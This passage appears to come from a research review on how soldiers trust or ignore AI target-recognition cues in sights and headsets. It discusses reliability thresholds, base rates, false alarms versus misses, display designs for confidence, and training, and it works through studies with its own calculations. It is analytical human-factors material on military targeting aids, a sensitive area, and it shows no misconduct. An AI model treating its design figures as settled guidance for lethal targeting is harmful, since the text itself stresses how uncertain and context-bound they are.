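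Live-fire evidence also counts against the idea that soldiers generally ignore these aids. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve soldiers fired at pop-up targets with a simulated identification aid on their rifles. Each run had ten enemy and five friendly targets, which differed in camouflage pattern, and tinted goggles made some runs darker than others. The number of friendly targets the soldiers shot depended strongly on the aid's reliability, which would not have happened if they had ignored it. This effect also varied with the darkness of the goggles. Using the aid caused no practical delay in the soldiers' first shots, and its reliability had no significant effect on how many enemy targets they missed.

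### When the soldier will have to answer for the shot

A soldier may also prefer his own judgement because he has to answer for the result. If he shoots a comrade after overruling his sight's cue, or loses a friend after holding fire because of the cue, few people will accept the sight's error rate as an excuse. If he relies on his own judgement, he can at least explain what he saw.

The evidence that responsibility has this effect is indirect. The students who chose to rely on their own decisions rather than the detector's were protecting their own earnings. When asked for their reasons in one of the experiments, only 23% wrote that they trusted the detector less than themselves. Most must have had some other reason, but the experiment did not vary how responsible they felt. Holbrook's participants deferred to the robot even when lives were supposedly at stake.

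People who trust their own judgment over an automated aid's do not always do so because they distrust machines. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, gave people in an X-ray screening task advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. They found high disuse of both. If soldiers discount a comrade's warning about as much as a detector's, making the detector more accurate will not solve the whole problem.

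Workload and risk may affect trust in human and automated advice differently. In a study by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016), *In Automation We Trust?*, people chose between conflicting suggestions from a human and an automated aid. Trust in the automated aid fell as workload rose, while trust in the human aid rose with perceived risk. The choice also seems to depend on who makes it. In *Leading the Convoy*, 29 members of special operations forces, with an average age of 38, decided differently from 126 students when human and automated advice about a convoy's route conflicted. The students' 81% is therefore a poor guide to how many soldiers would reject a better aid.

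Recent work with current software gives less cause for concern than either side's warnings suggest. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from 2024 in which people decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without labels from Athena AI, a commercial system that detects and labels objects. The labels had no significant effect on their choices in fairly simple scenes where people felt confident in what they saw.

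Ignoring a label does no harm if the person would have made the right choice anyway, so this result would count as disuse only if the labels could have corrected mistakes that people went on to make. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the ethical alarm about such labels is premature and some of the optimism unfounded. Darker or more confusing scenes would be a better test of disuse, because people would have more to gain from the labels and less reason to trust their own eyes. Soldiers' rejection of the IVAS headset is also not good evidence of disuse, since the headset gave many of them headaches.

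### Too much and too little trust in one session

The first Fort Sill experiment suggests that over-trust and disuse can occur in the same soldiers. In one sitting with one detector, the same students accepted some of its wrong answers and rejected some of its right ones.

Asking soldiers how much they trust a system therefore can't reveal whether they ignore good cues or follow bad ones. A gunner whose sight is far more reliable over open fields than in the woods might ignore half of its cues in the fields and follow nearly all of them in the woods. He might rate his trust at seven out of ten, and so might a colleague whose trust matches the sight's reliability in each place. A lecture on over-trust could help the gunner in the woods but make him ignore even more cues in the fields.

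Ratings can also mislead about the direction of the problem. In 2002, students spoke more favourably of automated aids but disused them more. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of this research, concludes that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. The Canadian experiments fit that conclusion. Participants who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but their beliefs about its reliability were not closely related to how much they relied on it. In a second experiment from the same project, changing how people activated the aid and how it displayed its reply altered their trust, but generally not their reliance.

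## How reliable a cue must be, and why rare targets change the answer

If 95 of a detector's 100 marks are on real targets, the main danger is that soldiers ignore them, but if only 10 are, the main danger is that soldiers obey them. People who fear over-trust and people who fear disuse therefore disagree partly about how good the detectors are. Researchers have looked for the reliability below which an aid does more harm than good, and the figure they quote most often is 70%.

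### Where the 70% figure comes from

Wickens and Stephen Dixon published that estimate in 2007. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) explains how they reached it. Wickens and Dixon collected 16 studies of people who worked with imperfect aids, which gave 35 comparisons with unaided work. A comparison scored 1 if the aid made people significantly better, −1 if it made them significantly worse and 0 if it did neither. A few scored 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aids' reliability, meaning the share of an aid's decisions that were right, including decisions to stay silent. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

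This scoring gives a small benefit the same weight as a large one. Rein and colleagues, who wanted a standard for a tool that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft may come too close, repeated the analysis with the size of each effect. They dropped studies that had no proper unaided comparison and added newer ones, which left 12 studies and 34 comparisons. Their line was

d = 7.11r − 4.64

Here r is the aid's reliability and d is the difference the aid made, in standard deviations. The difference is zero when r is 0.65, close to the earlier estimate. But the confidence interval for that value now runs from 0.39 to 0.72, and reliability explains only about a quarter of the variation in d.

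Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse. Both came from the same research group, and in both, people flew a simulated aircraft while doing other tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that without those two studies, the data contain no crossing point.

The 70% figure comes mostly from studies of busy pilots, and it may be too strict for someone whose only task is to search. Studies closer to a soldier's job found benefits near or below that level. In two visual search experiments, aids that were 67% and 75% reliable helped people a great deal. The combat identification aid that Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested produced a significant improvement at 88% reliability, and a smaller one at 75% that could have been due to chance.

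Monfort's (2017) doctoral dissertation, *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, tested whether the 70% figure holds for people looking for military vehicles and found no single threshold. The reliability an aid needed before it helped depended on whether its errors were misses or false alarms, how far away the vehicles were, whether the task was to find a vehicle or name its type, and how performance was measured. An army that writes "at least 70% reliable" into a contract therefore specifies very little unless it also says what the soldier will be doing.

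### A break-even point for the arrow

The Colorado experiment with toy blocks gives enough figures to work out a threshold for one cue. The students of Warden and colleagues were right 65% of the time without a cue, 89% with a correct arrow and 13% with a wrong one. If r is the share of arrows that are right, students do equally well with and without the arrow when

0.89r + 0.13(1 − r) = 0.65

This gives an r of about 0.68. A correct arrow added 24 percentage points and a wrong one took away 52, so correct arrows have to outnumber wrong ones by slightly more than two to one to break even. The result is close to 70% partly by chance, because it depends on three assumptions and changes a lot when they do.

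The calculation assumes that students would use the arrow in the same way however often it was wrong. But they would probably check it more carefully if it were right only half the time. Someone who could ignore a bad cue completely would do no worse with it than without it, unless it distracted them.

The break-even calculation also assumes that the unaided trials are a fair comparison, but the target was absent when an arrow was wrong and usually present when there was no cue. If students without an arrow would have been right on 43% of the target-absent trials, as they were with a wrong icon, then the wrong arrow lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points instead of 52, and the break-even point drops to about 56%.

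The equation weights every error equally. If following a wrong arrow is five times as bad as failing to find the target, the break-even point rises from 68% to about 92%.

The equation also leaves out time. The arrow saved students about 10 seconds per search, so a squad in a hurry might accept an arrow that didn't improve accuracy. By the same equation, the icon breaks even at about 59% reliability because a wrong icon hurt accuracy less, but students took longer with it than with no cue.

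### When people already search well

All these figures come from people who were wrong a third of the time when unaided. *Cooking Up a Better AR Experience* (Raikwar, 2024), a dissertation from the same university, describes an experiment on people who did much better unaided. The errors in its cues came from a working detector instead of being planned by researchers. A neural network searched images from a small camera on the headset for 40 toy-block objects and pointed an arrow towards whichever one it identified as the target. It kept analysing the images during the search, so it could correct the arrow when the wearer turned the right way.

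The detector pointed to the right object on 88.9% of trials on average. That figure is no guide to current detectors, because Raikwar and colleagues first published the experiment in 2023, chose a very small network for its speed and trained it only on computer-generated pictures. How people performed with a detector of that quality still matters. Of the 53 participants, 25 used the detector and 28 had arrows that were always right. Everyone also searched without a cue.

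| | Accuracy without a cue | Accuracy with the arrow | Time without a cue | Time with the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect arrow | 88.5% | 98.8% | 9.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Arrow from the detector | 89.6% | 90.7% | 9.7 s | 8.3 s |

When the detector was wrong one time in nine, nearly all of the gain in accuracy and three-quarters of the gain in speed disappeared. The remaining difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, while the difference in time was small but statistically significant.

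The same break-even sum helps to explain this. Raikwar reports that people were right on 33.1% of trials when the arrow was wrong, and on 88.3% when it was correct. The second figure must be a mistake, since the overall accuracy of 90.7% cannot be higher than both of its parts. Working back from the overall accuracy gives about 98% for trials with a correct arrow. The equation becomes

0.979r + 0.331(1 − r) = 0.896

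and r is about 0.87. People who were right nine times in ten by themselves needed an arrow that was right almost as often before it improved their accuracy at all. This is a firmer comparison than the one from the earlier experiment, because the true target was always in the room, with or without a correct arrow.

Raikwar concludes that a real detector produces more automation bias than scripted errors do. The accuracy figures don't support that. When the arrow was wrong, people were right on about a third of trials with the real detector, compared with 13% in the scripted experiment. The blocks may have been easier to tell apart in the real-detector experiment, which would also explain why people did better unaided there.

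How reliable a cue must be should therefore depend on how well the soldier can see. A rifleman who recognises nearly everyone in an open field at noon could lose accuracy by using a detector that is right 80% of the time. At night, when he is often wrong himself, the same detector could help him a good deal, provided the dark doesn't make the detector less accurate too.

### When few of the objects are targets

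In both Colorado experiments, an arrow appeared on every cued trial, and most arrows were right because the researchers or the detector had a particular object to find. A detector on patrol has to determine whether anything in view should be marked, and most of what it examines is harmless.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector marks 90% of targets (its hit rate) and 5% of everything else (its false-alarm rate). If p is the share of objects that are targets, the chance that a marked object is a target is

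positive predictive value = 0.90p / (0.90p + 0.05(1 − p))

The table applies this to 10,000 objects.

| Share of objects that are targets | Targets marked | Other objects marked | Marks that are right | Objects judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1,800 of 2,000 | 400 of 8,000 | 82% | 94% |
| 1 in 20 | 450 of 500 | 475 of 9,500 | 49% | 95% |
| 1 in 200 | 45 of 50 | about 498 of 9,950 | 8% | 95% |

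The detector is as good in the last row as in the first. But a soldier who learned to trust it on a range where every fifth figure was an enemy would be badly misled in a town where one person in 200 is. For 82% of its marks in the town to be right, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, one-fiftieth of its current rate. If the arrow's break-even point of 68% applied to this detector, its accuracy would be below that point wherever fewer than about one object in nine was a target.

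An overall reliability figure can hide the problem. In the last column, it rises slightly as targets become rarer, because the detector is scored as correct for every harmless object it leaves unmarked. A broken detector that never marked anything would score 99.5% in the town. The reliability of Rein and colleagues' aircraft warning tool also depended on how many harmless encounters they counted. It was above 72%, the top of their confidence interval, when they included a large set that the tool had correctly ignored, and below 39%, the bottom of the interval, when they included none.

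### A mark as a place to look

A detector with a low predictive value can still be useful. In the town, a marked person is about 16 times as likely to be an enemy as a person picked at random. Someone with time to check all 543 marked people would find 45 of the 50 targets without looking at the other 9,457. In one of the visual-search experiments in the analysis by Rein and colleagues, only 23% of an aid's alerts were right, yet people searched much better with it than without it.

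Marks can help even when none of them is on the target. In their 2019 experiment, Graybeal and colleagues had soldiers search a 60-degree arc of people for a gunman, and placed some marks 1 to 4 degrees to one side of him. By a strict count, those marks had a reliability of zero. At the longest range, a mark 1 degree off still cut the average search by about 31 seconds, and a mark 4 degrees off cut it by about 23. Soldiers took 8 seconds longer at that range with a mark 4 degrees off than with a perfect mark, but at the closest range the difference was not significant.

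The soldiers could use such inaccurate marks because they checked them. They had practised with marks that were 4 degrees off, had up to 90 seconds, and could identify the gunman once they saw the rifle. When they chose someone at the longest range, they chose the gunman 99.7% of the time. In an earlier pilot with a narrower arc to search, however, a 4-degree error at long range removed nearly all of the benefit, because a roughly correct mark helps less when the search area is already small.

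This explains much of the difference between the hopeful results and the alarming ones. An inaccurate mark can be very useful to a soldier who treats it as a place to look and has time to look, but it is dangerous if he accepts it without checking. Marks must be much more reliable for a soldier who doesn't check them, and in a fight he can go from checking to not checking within a second.

### False marks and missing marks

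Two equally reliable detectors can also affect soldiers differently if one tends to raise false alarms and the other tends to miss targets. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting on a cue, from reliance, which in this narrower sense means relaxing when there is no cue. A soldier has reason to comply less after false alarms and to rely less after misses.

When targets are rare, a mark is much less reliable than the absence of one. In the town with one enemy in 200 people, 11 out of 12 marks are false, so a soldier should be slow to act on one. Only about one unmarked person in 1,900 is an enemy, so he has good reason to relax when the display is empty. But the detector still misses one enemy in ten, and a soldier who has relaxed is likely to miss that enemy too.

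*Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of error for the Army's night-vision laboratory. In the study, 140 students and online workers had to click on every tank in still pictures of grassland. Six "systems" with reliabilities from 25% to 100% marked possible tanks with icons, one system at a time. In half of the design the errors were tanks without icons, and in the other half they were icons on houses.

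Missing icons never made people perform worse than they did without help, even when three-quarters of the tanks had no icon. People searched for longer and found the unmarked tanks themselves. False icons did harm even when there were fairly few of them. People who saw false icons had every tank marked for them, yet they were more than four times as likely to miss tanks as people who dealt with missing icons, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. They also spent less time on each picture as the number of false icons rose, which the researchers interpreted as giving up.

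The two groups were less comparable than their shared percentages suggest, because reliability meant the share of icons that were on tanks in the group with false icons, and the share of tanks that had icons in the other. At 25%, the first group had 9 tanks to find among 27 marked houses, while the second had 36 tanks. People tend to overlook rare things in a search even without machine cues, so the shortage of tanks may explain part of the loss. Low motivation may also explain some of it, because the online workers earned $3 and nobody's safety depended on their answers.

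Participants barely seemed to notice that they performed worse with false icons than with missing ones. They rated their trust and workload much the same for both kinds of error, and reported that missing icons drained them more. An army that chose whichever detector users found less tiring could therefore pick the one that made them miss more tanks.

False icons did more harm at longer distances, probably because people could not check distant icons as easily. Monfort and colleagues conclude that aids need to be more reliable for distant targets than for close ones. This requirement is awkward because detectors are likely to be weakest at long range.

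### Two aids that were both 60% reliable

A second Army experiment suggests that false alarms are worse than misses for only some people. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, had 24 students act as gunners in a simulated vehicle while supervising or driving a robot and answering questions about the mission. Vibrating pads around the waist and a symbol on the screen showed the direction of hostile targets. The aid gave false alarms to half of the students and missed targets for the other half.

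| | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile targets cued | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| False alarms | 8 | 0 |
| Correct silences | 2 | 10 |
| Reliability | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Cues that were right | 10 of 18 (56%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

Which aid was worse depended on how well students thought they could concentrate and switch between tasks, which they had rated in a questionnaire before the experiment. Those who rated themselves highly found more hostile targets with the aid that missed most of them. They apparently kept looking for themselves when using that aid, but ignored cues from the aid that raised false alarms, even though those cues would have led them to every target. Students who rated themselves poorly did better with the aid that raised false alarms because they followed its cues. They did badly with the other aid because they took the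 absence of a cue to mean there was no target.

The students also had to report civilians, whom neither aid ever cued. Students with high ratings for attention noticed more civilians when using the aid prone to misses, which fits the idea that they were watching the scene instead of waiting for a cue. But students with high and low ratings did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the aids.

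Only 12 students used each aid, so each of these comparisons rests on a handful of people. Nobody worked without an aid, so the experiment can't show whether either aid was so unreliable that people would have done better alone. It does help explain why earlier experiments disagreed. According to Chen and Terrence, some found that false alarms affect only compliance and misses only reliance, while others found that false alarms damage both. Different mixtures of people could produce either result. These gunners also had three jobs. Monfort's participants could make up for missing icons by searching longer, but a gunner who is driving a robot has no spare time to do that.

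### Setting the threshold when errors have different costs

If false alarms and misses did equal harm, a designer would mark any object that was more likely than not to be a target. When they don't, the standard rule is to mark an object if

P > F / (F + M)

where P is the probability that the object is a target, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should mark anything with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being a target, or about 5%. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, it should wait until it is 80% sure.

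The rarity of targets affects P. Suppose a shape in a window is ten times as likely to come from a gunman as from anything harmless. In a place where one shape in five is a gunman, the probability that this shape is a gunman is 71%. Where only one in 200 is, the probability is just under 5%. A designer who cares 20 times as much about misses as about false alarms clearly should have the software mark the shape in the first place, but could go either way in the second. A fixed setting cannot be right for both, and the software cannot reliably detect which place it is in unless someone enters that information.

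The harm from a false alarm, F, is harder to state than the formula suggests because it depends on how the soldier responds. If he takes a closer look, he loses a second or two, and a low threshold makes sense. If he fires, he may kill a farmer. The same box can lead to either response, so the designer is choosing a threshold without knowing F. In the tank experiment, false icons also made people miss real tanks, a harm that a simple count of wasted seconds would leave out.

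Some sensors under development in 2018 were meant to let soldiers adjust the threshold. Monfort and colleagues recommend limits on the adjustment, training in its use, or both. Soldiers may choose a very sensitive setting because a missed enemy seems much more dangerous than a false alarm. They could then find fewer enemies than before and, if they judged the two kinds of error as the participants did, still trust the display as much.

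## Whether display design can keep soldiers' judgment sound

A box around a possible target looks the same whether the detector's score was barely above the threshold or close to 1, so a soldier can't tell a doubtful cue from a strong one. Designers have proposed several ways to show the difference, or to keep the soldier looking at the scene for himself. Most of these come from medicine or from searches of still pictures, and the few trials with soldiers have been less encouraging.

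### Softer highlights

Kneusel and Mozer (2016) report in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* that experts who search satellite and medical images tend to reject software that draws boxes on their pictures. They proposed highlighting each part of the picture more or less strongly, depending on the software's score for it. In the village example, the soldier in the open would be brightest, the rock would have almost no glow, and the soldier in the bush would still have a faint one because no threshold cuts off the low scores. People searched both artificial and natural images more successfully with these soft highlights than with hard ones.

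The Army's virtual checkpoint experiment, *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, tried a soft glow in a moving scene. Soldiers rated their frustration at 45 with the glow and 36 with no marks. Their rating with the box, 38, did not differ reliably from either. Several soldiers said the glow made their eyes uncomfortable. With the glow, the soldiers also spent less time looking at the approaching man and more at the roads, buildings and sky. When a civilian appeared in a window while they were watching the man, they reported the civilian 81% of the time with the glow, compared with 90% when the civilian's appearance did not depend on where they were looking.

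Flicker is the most likely cause. The researchers drew the glow with random speckle, to imitate the limited resolution of real headsets, and changed its width every quarter of a second. A speckled glow stays in place on a still picture, but around a walking man it moves with him and shimmers, right where the soldier is trying to study a camouflage pattern.

Soft highlights may have worked in still images because their strength varied with how likely a figure was to be the right one. The glow's strength also did not depend on that likelihood, and about a third of the civilians had the same glow. So the experiment is stronger evidence against a flickering, ungraded glow than against soft highlights in general. The soldiers classified the approaching man about as accurately with the glow as with the box, and did so when he was about two metres farther away. Those who were more frustrated with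 the glow made more errors, but struggling with the task could have caused the frustration.

A simpler kind of highlight marks every object, whether or not it is a target. *Errors in Visual Search*, by Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, describes online experiments in which people made fewer errors when highlights marked the position of every item in a noisy picture. A soldier's display could similarly mark every human figure and leave him to work out who each one was. It could still miss people, but it could not mislead him about which were enemies. In a crowded market, however, it would cover the view with marks that told him very little.

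### Marks that show confidence

A display can also keep the box and add a sign of how strong the score is. Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe tested this in 2017 by giving people with no medical training a simulated version of the software that marks X-rays. Targets differed from other items in colour, which people could see, and in a second signal that only the software could detect. People did better overall when the marks varied with the strength of that second signal than when identical marks appeared on every item whose signal passed a threshold. The advantage was about the same whether targets were common or rare.

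This was a favourable case for an aid, because the software always had information that the searcher lacked. A detector that works from the same dim picture the soldier sees can add less new information.

The rarity of targets also affects what a confidence display means. Suppose developers adjust a confidence bar on a training range where one figure in five is an enemy, so that when it reads 80%, the person is an enemy 80% of the time. An 80% reading then means that the software's evidence has raised the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. In the town where one person in 200 is an enemy, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:199 to 16:199, a probability of about 7%. Unless someone corrects the bar for the new place, it will still read 80%. An exact figure could then mislead a soldier more than a plain box, which gives no probability.

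### A threat estimate that changed as the man approached

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested graded marks with soldiers. They reused the virtual checkpoint, where the guard decides from a man's camouflage whether to shoot him or let him pass. The display always drew a box around the approaching man. In two of the three blocks of trials, it also showed a threat estimate above the box, from 0 (certainly friendly) to 100 (certainly enemy). The estimate appeared as a bar in one version and as a row of ten dots in the other. At an estimate of 75, the bar was three-quarters full and eight dots were filled.

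The estimate changed ten times a second and became steadier and more accurate as the man came closer. The movement was meant to convey uncertainty, since a bar that jumps around is harder to treat as final. The dots were based on evidence that people understand "eight out of ten" better than a percentage. Gardony and colleagues expected the estimates to make soldiers more accurate, and the dots to work best.

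Thirty-six active-duty soldiers took part. The researchers excluded four for discomfort, very poor performance or incomplete data. They also dropped 16 blocks in which eye tracking suggested the soldier was drowsy, which removed three more soldiers and left 29.

To get faster decisions than in the first checkpoint experiment, the researchers awarded points, shortened the longest starting distance from 100 metres to 75, and gave each trial a 0.5% chance of ending early, with an enemy firing or a friend disappearing. The average response time fell from 15.7 seconds to 3.3. When the uniform was unambiguous, soldiers were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 6.6% in the first experiment. The two experiments had different soldiers and different ways of calculating error, but the rise is so large that haste probably explains much of it.

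Neither form of the estimate reduced overall error. Soldiers misjudged about 40% of the men who started far away and 30% of those who started nearer, with little difference between displays.

However, the estimates may have changed which mistakes the soldiers made. For distant men in unambiguous uniforms, about 18% of "enemy" calls were wrong with the plain box, 33% with the dots and 39% with the bar. The share of "friendly" calls that were wrong stayed between 37% and 39%.

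Half of the approaching men were enemies, which makes it possible to work out roughly what these rates mean for 100 distant men. If q is the share whom soldiers called enemies, e the share of those calls that were wrong and f the share of "friendly" calls that were wrong, then

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)f = 0.5

The left side counts the enemies whom soldiers recognised plus those they let pass. Solving for q gives these approximate results:

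| Display | Men called enemies | Friends shot | Enemies let pass | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 27 | 4.9 | 27.6 | 32.5 |
| Box with ten dots | 43 | 14.3 | 21.0 | 35.3 |
| Box with bar | 50 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 39.0 |

By this calculation, soldiers with an estimate stopped more enemies but shot roughly three to four times as many friends. Most of that change would not show up in a count of total errors.

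The evidence for the change is weak. Some of the printed 95% intervals do not match their estimates. The bar's estimate is 39%, but its interval is 1% to 22%. The same interval appears beside the figure for nearby men with a plain box, so it is probably a copying mistake. The interval for the dots, 20% to 47%, fits its estimate but overlaps with the plain box's 6% to 34%. Gardony and colleagues compared "enemy" calls with "friendly" calls under each display, but did not report a direct test between displays on this measure.

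Gardony and colleagues interpret the result to mean that soldiers trust their own eyes when a man is close and rely on the estimate when he is hard to see. With a plain box, the soldiers were cautious about calling anyone in a clear uniform an enemy, which the researchers attribute to military training against friendly fire. The estimate seemed to remove that caution at long range. But if fear of shooting a friend explained the caution, soldiers should have been most cautious when the uniform was ambiguous, and they called 55% of the men in moderately blended patterns enemies.

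Soldiers who can't see a target well are sensible to rely on an aid if it works well in those conditions. The aid's estimate was least accurate when the man was far away, and the soldiers usually answered within a few seconds. Gardony and colleagues do not report how often the estimate was right when soldiers answered, so the result could reflect either over-trust or reasonable reliance on a poor estimate. A coding error also made distant men appear about a second late, by varying amounts, so the researchers left response times out of their analysis. They also give no results for the civilians in the windows. The experiment therefore does not show whether confidence marks reduce tunnelling, which is one of the main reasons for proposing them.

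### Showing how often the aid is right

A display can show how reliable the aid is in general, rather than estimate the threat from one man, and leave the soldier to combine that information with what he sees. The earlier Canadian research found that people relied appropriately on a friend-identification aid once researchers told them how reliable it was. In 2011, Heather Neyedli, Justin Hollands and Greg Jamieson tested whether a display could provide that information continuously.

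The researchers built four displays. Each showed the aid's answer and its reliability, either in one symbol or separately, using either a pie chart or a random mesh pattern. Participants engaged targets in simulated combat in one experiment and briefly viewed still scenes in the other.

Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both its answer and its reliability than when separate symbols did. They also told friends from enemies better with the mesh than with the pie, although in the second experiment this advantage appeared only when the aid was less reliable. Combining the symbols probably helped because a person in a hurry can read "unknown" and skip a separate gauge, but can't easily ignore reliability shown in the same symbol.

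These results are more promising than those from the checkpoint, but the researchers knew the aid's true reliability because they had set it. A detector in the field would need some way to estimate it. *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability* (Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh, 2026) proposes headset cues with a reliability estimate that changes as evidence accumulates. This would be hard to do on a patrol, because only cues that someone checks add evidence, and a few checks give an imprecise estimate. If a squad checks 20 cues and finds 14 correct, the observed reliability is 70%, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 48% and 85%. By the time the squad has checked enough cues for a firm estimate, it may have moved from fields into woods, where the detector's reliability may differ.

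### Showing where the target might be

Sometimes the detector finds a real target but the display marks the wrong place. A circle around the mark can show how large the error might be. If the mark could be off by 4 degrees, the circle would need a radius of about 21 metres at a distance of 300 metres. The soldier would then know to search an area instead of accepting the man nearest the mark as the target.

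Surgeons have a similar problem when a headset guides a drill but loses track of the drill's exact position. Acherki, Nigay and colleagues (2026), in *Visualization of Tracking Uncertainty in AR-based Surgical Guidance*, showed the uncertainty as a cone, a circle, a gauge or a colour. They tested these with 24 non-surgeons and then with four surgeons. Showing the uncertainty improved drilling accuracy by 24%, but the task took 76% longer. Users also felt more confident and trusted the guidance more.

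A surgeon may accept that trade-off, but if a soldier's decision slowed by the same proportion, two seconds would become three and a half. The percentages won't carry over exactly, because drilling is a slow task that requires steady alignment, but extra information still takes time to use.

*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* describes tactical map displays that showed how uncertain the software's identification of a target was, either in a label or with a dot that revealed details when the user hovered over it. The simulated battle paused at decision points so that researchers could assess what users understood. A commander at a screen might have time to use such details well, but a rifleman has no cursor and may have to act before he can read a label.

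### A picture to compare with the scene

Another approach is to make checking easier, without giving the soldier any probabilities. Warden and colleagues kept a picture of the target in view while students searched. When the cue was wrong, the picture misled students less often than an arrow did. But the picture, unlike the arrow, never pointed at the lookalike, which could also explain the difference. Giving everyone the arrow and only half of them the picture would better test whether comparison helps.

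A reference picture suits a forward observer looking for a particular vehicle. It helps less when the target could be any hostile person, because no single picture can represent them all. A close-up from the sight's camera of the person the AI has boxed might be more useful, since it could show, for example, that he is a farmer holding a shovel. But the close-up would take up space in the display, and at long range it might be only a few enlarged pixels.

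Explanations can increase over-trust, although designers often suggest them as a remedy. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making*, cite several studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions, and research attributing this to people not thinking the explanations through. A label such as "armed man: elongated object in hands" could have this effect, because the description also fits a man holding a shovel. A close-up lets the soldier interpret the image himself.

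Liu and colleagues also describe designs that make people think before they accept an answer. A sight might require the soldier to classify a person before it shows its own classification. He would then form his first judgement without the sight's influence, although people in Holbrook's drone experiment often abandoned theirs when the robot disagreed. The extra step also takes time when he has the least to spare.

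### Switching the overlays off

Anduril's headset has a control that removes everything from the display. Quay Barnett told DefenseScoop that the wearer could return to his "organic field of view". He also said the company had cut some functions from about 21 button presses to two. Speed matters because a soldier under fire will not search a menu for a way to clear his view.

Clearing the display should remove clutter and may help a soldier who knows the symbols are holding his attention, but the company has published no test of either effect. The control also depends on the soldier noticing the problem, and in the Australian trial, soldiers whose teams missed a target did not feel that the display had made them less aware. A soldier who trusts the cues too much has even less reason to switch them off.

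The control also cannot undo the effect of a cue the soldier has already seen. If a box has led him to believe that a man by a wall is an enemy, he will still remember where the box was after it disappears. At night, the second version of Anduril's headset shows the scene on a screen, so clearing the overlays would still leave him with the camera's picture and all its limits.

Some mammography software shows its assessment of a spot only when the radiologist selects that spot. A rifle sight could likewise stay blank until the soldier asked about someone he had already noticed. He would search without marks to distract him, and the sight could help him identify the people he asked about. But he would lose the main benefit of a cue for finding targets, which is that it points out people he has overlooked.

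### When an easy cue is hard to check

Liu and colleagues expected that a display that took less mental effort to read would leave people more attention for judging an AI's advice. They asked 32 people wearing Apple Vision Pro headsets to choose the best of four targets in a two-floor building, using several criteria and under time pressure. The AI suggested a target and was right 75% of the time. In one condition, the headset drew the targets in their real positions, as if people could see through the walls and floors, and in the other it showed a minimap.

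People relied on the suggestions less appropriately with the see-through view, mainly because they accepted more wrong ones. In interviews, they said they had trouble perceiving the scene, had illusions about how near targets were, and trusted suggestions more when these seemed physically present. The view did help them work out where things were. The result bears on the advertised headsets that would show threats behind walls, although the task was not a search for enemies. A soldier can't check such a symbol by looking at the person it marks, because the wall blocks the view.

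The experiments with arrows and head-mounted cues both suggest that sparing people the work of reading a map or looking down at a tablet saves seconds but may also remove a check against mistakes.

Designers don't always have to slow soldiers down to make them more careful. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson found that a combined symbol was easier to take in than separate ones, and that people relied on it more appropriately. The warning was part of the information that was easiest to read.

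Where a slower display helps, its value depends on how often the detector is wrong. Suppose the display adds three seconds per cue and lets soldiers catch 60 in 100 wrong cues instead of 20. Over 100 cues, it adds 300 seconds. If 25 of the cues are wrong, it prevents ten errors, at 30 seconds per error prevented. If only two are wrong, it prevents 0.8 errors on average, at more than six minutes per error prevented. A squad might reasonably want the slower display in woods at dusk, where the detector may be wrong more often, and the faster one in open fields at noon.

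A designer could also make a display that helps soldiers find people but leaves the soldiers to identify them. An arrow could direct the soldier towards a man outside his view and disappear once the man came into sight, so that no marking obscured or labelled him. This would preserve much of the time saving from arrows. But the soldier would still know that the arrow had pointed to the man, and soldiers in Reiner and colleagues' experiment treated even an unlabelled highlight as a hint about whose side someone was on.

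## Whether training and unit procedures can prevent over-trust

Even an arrow that disappears shows a soldier whom to suspect, so display design alone won't keep his judgment independent. An army can also warn soldiers that the detector makes mistakes, show them those mistakes in training, have them regularly practise searching without it, or change who must confirm a target before anyone fires.

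A warning is the easiest measure, but the written warning in the Colorado experiment had little effect. Parasuraman and Manzey went further in their 2010 review and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Experiments from Manzey's own laboratory in Berlin are more encouraging, at least for training in which the machine fails.

### Letting trainees see the machine fail

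*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 engineering students were taught to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by calling up tank levels, flow rates and graphs. The researchers warned all the students that it could fail and told them to cross-check it.

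During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students, but for the others it failed to report two of the ten faults. Students recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter reviewed the records with them after each 20-minute unit, so nobody could overlook the aid's failures.

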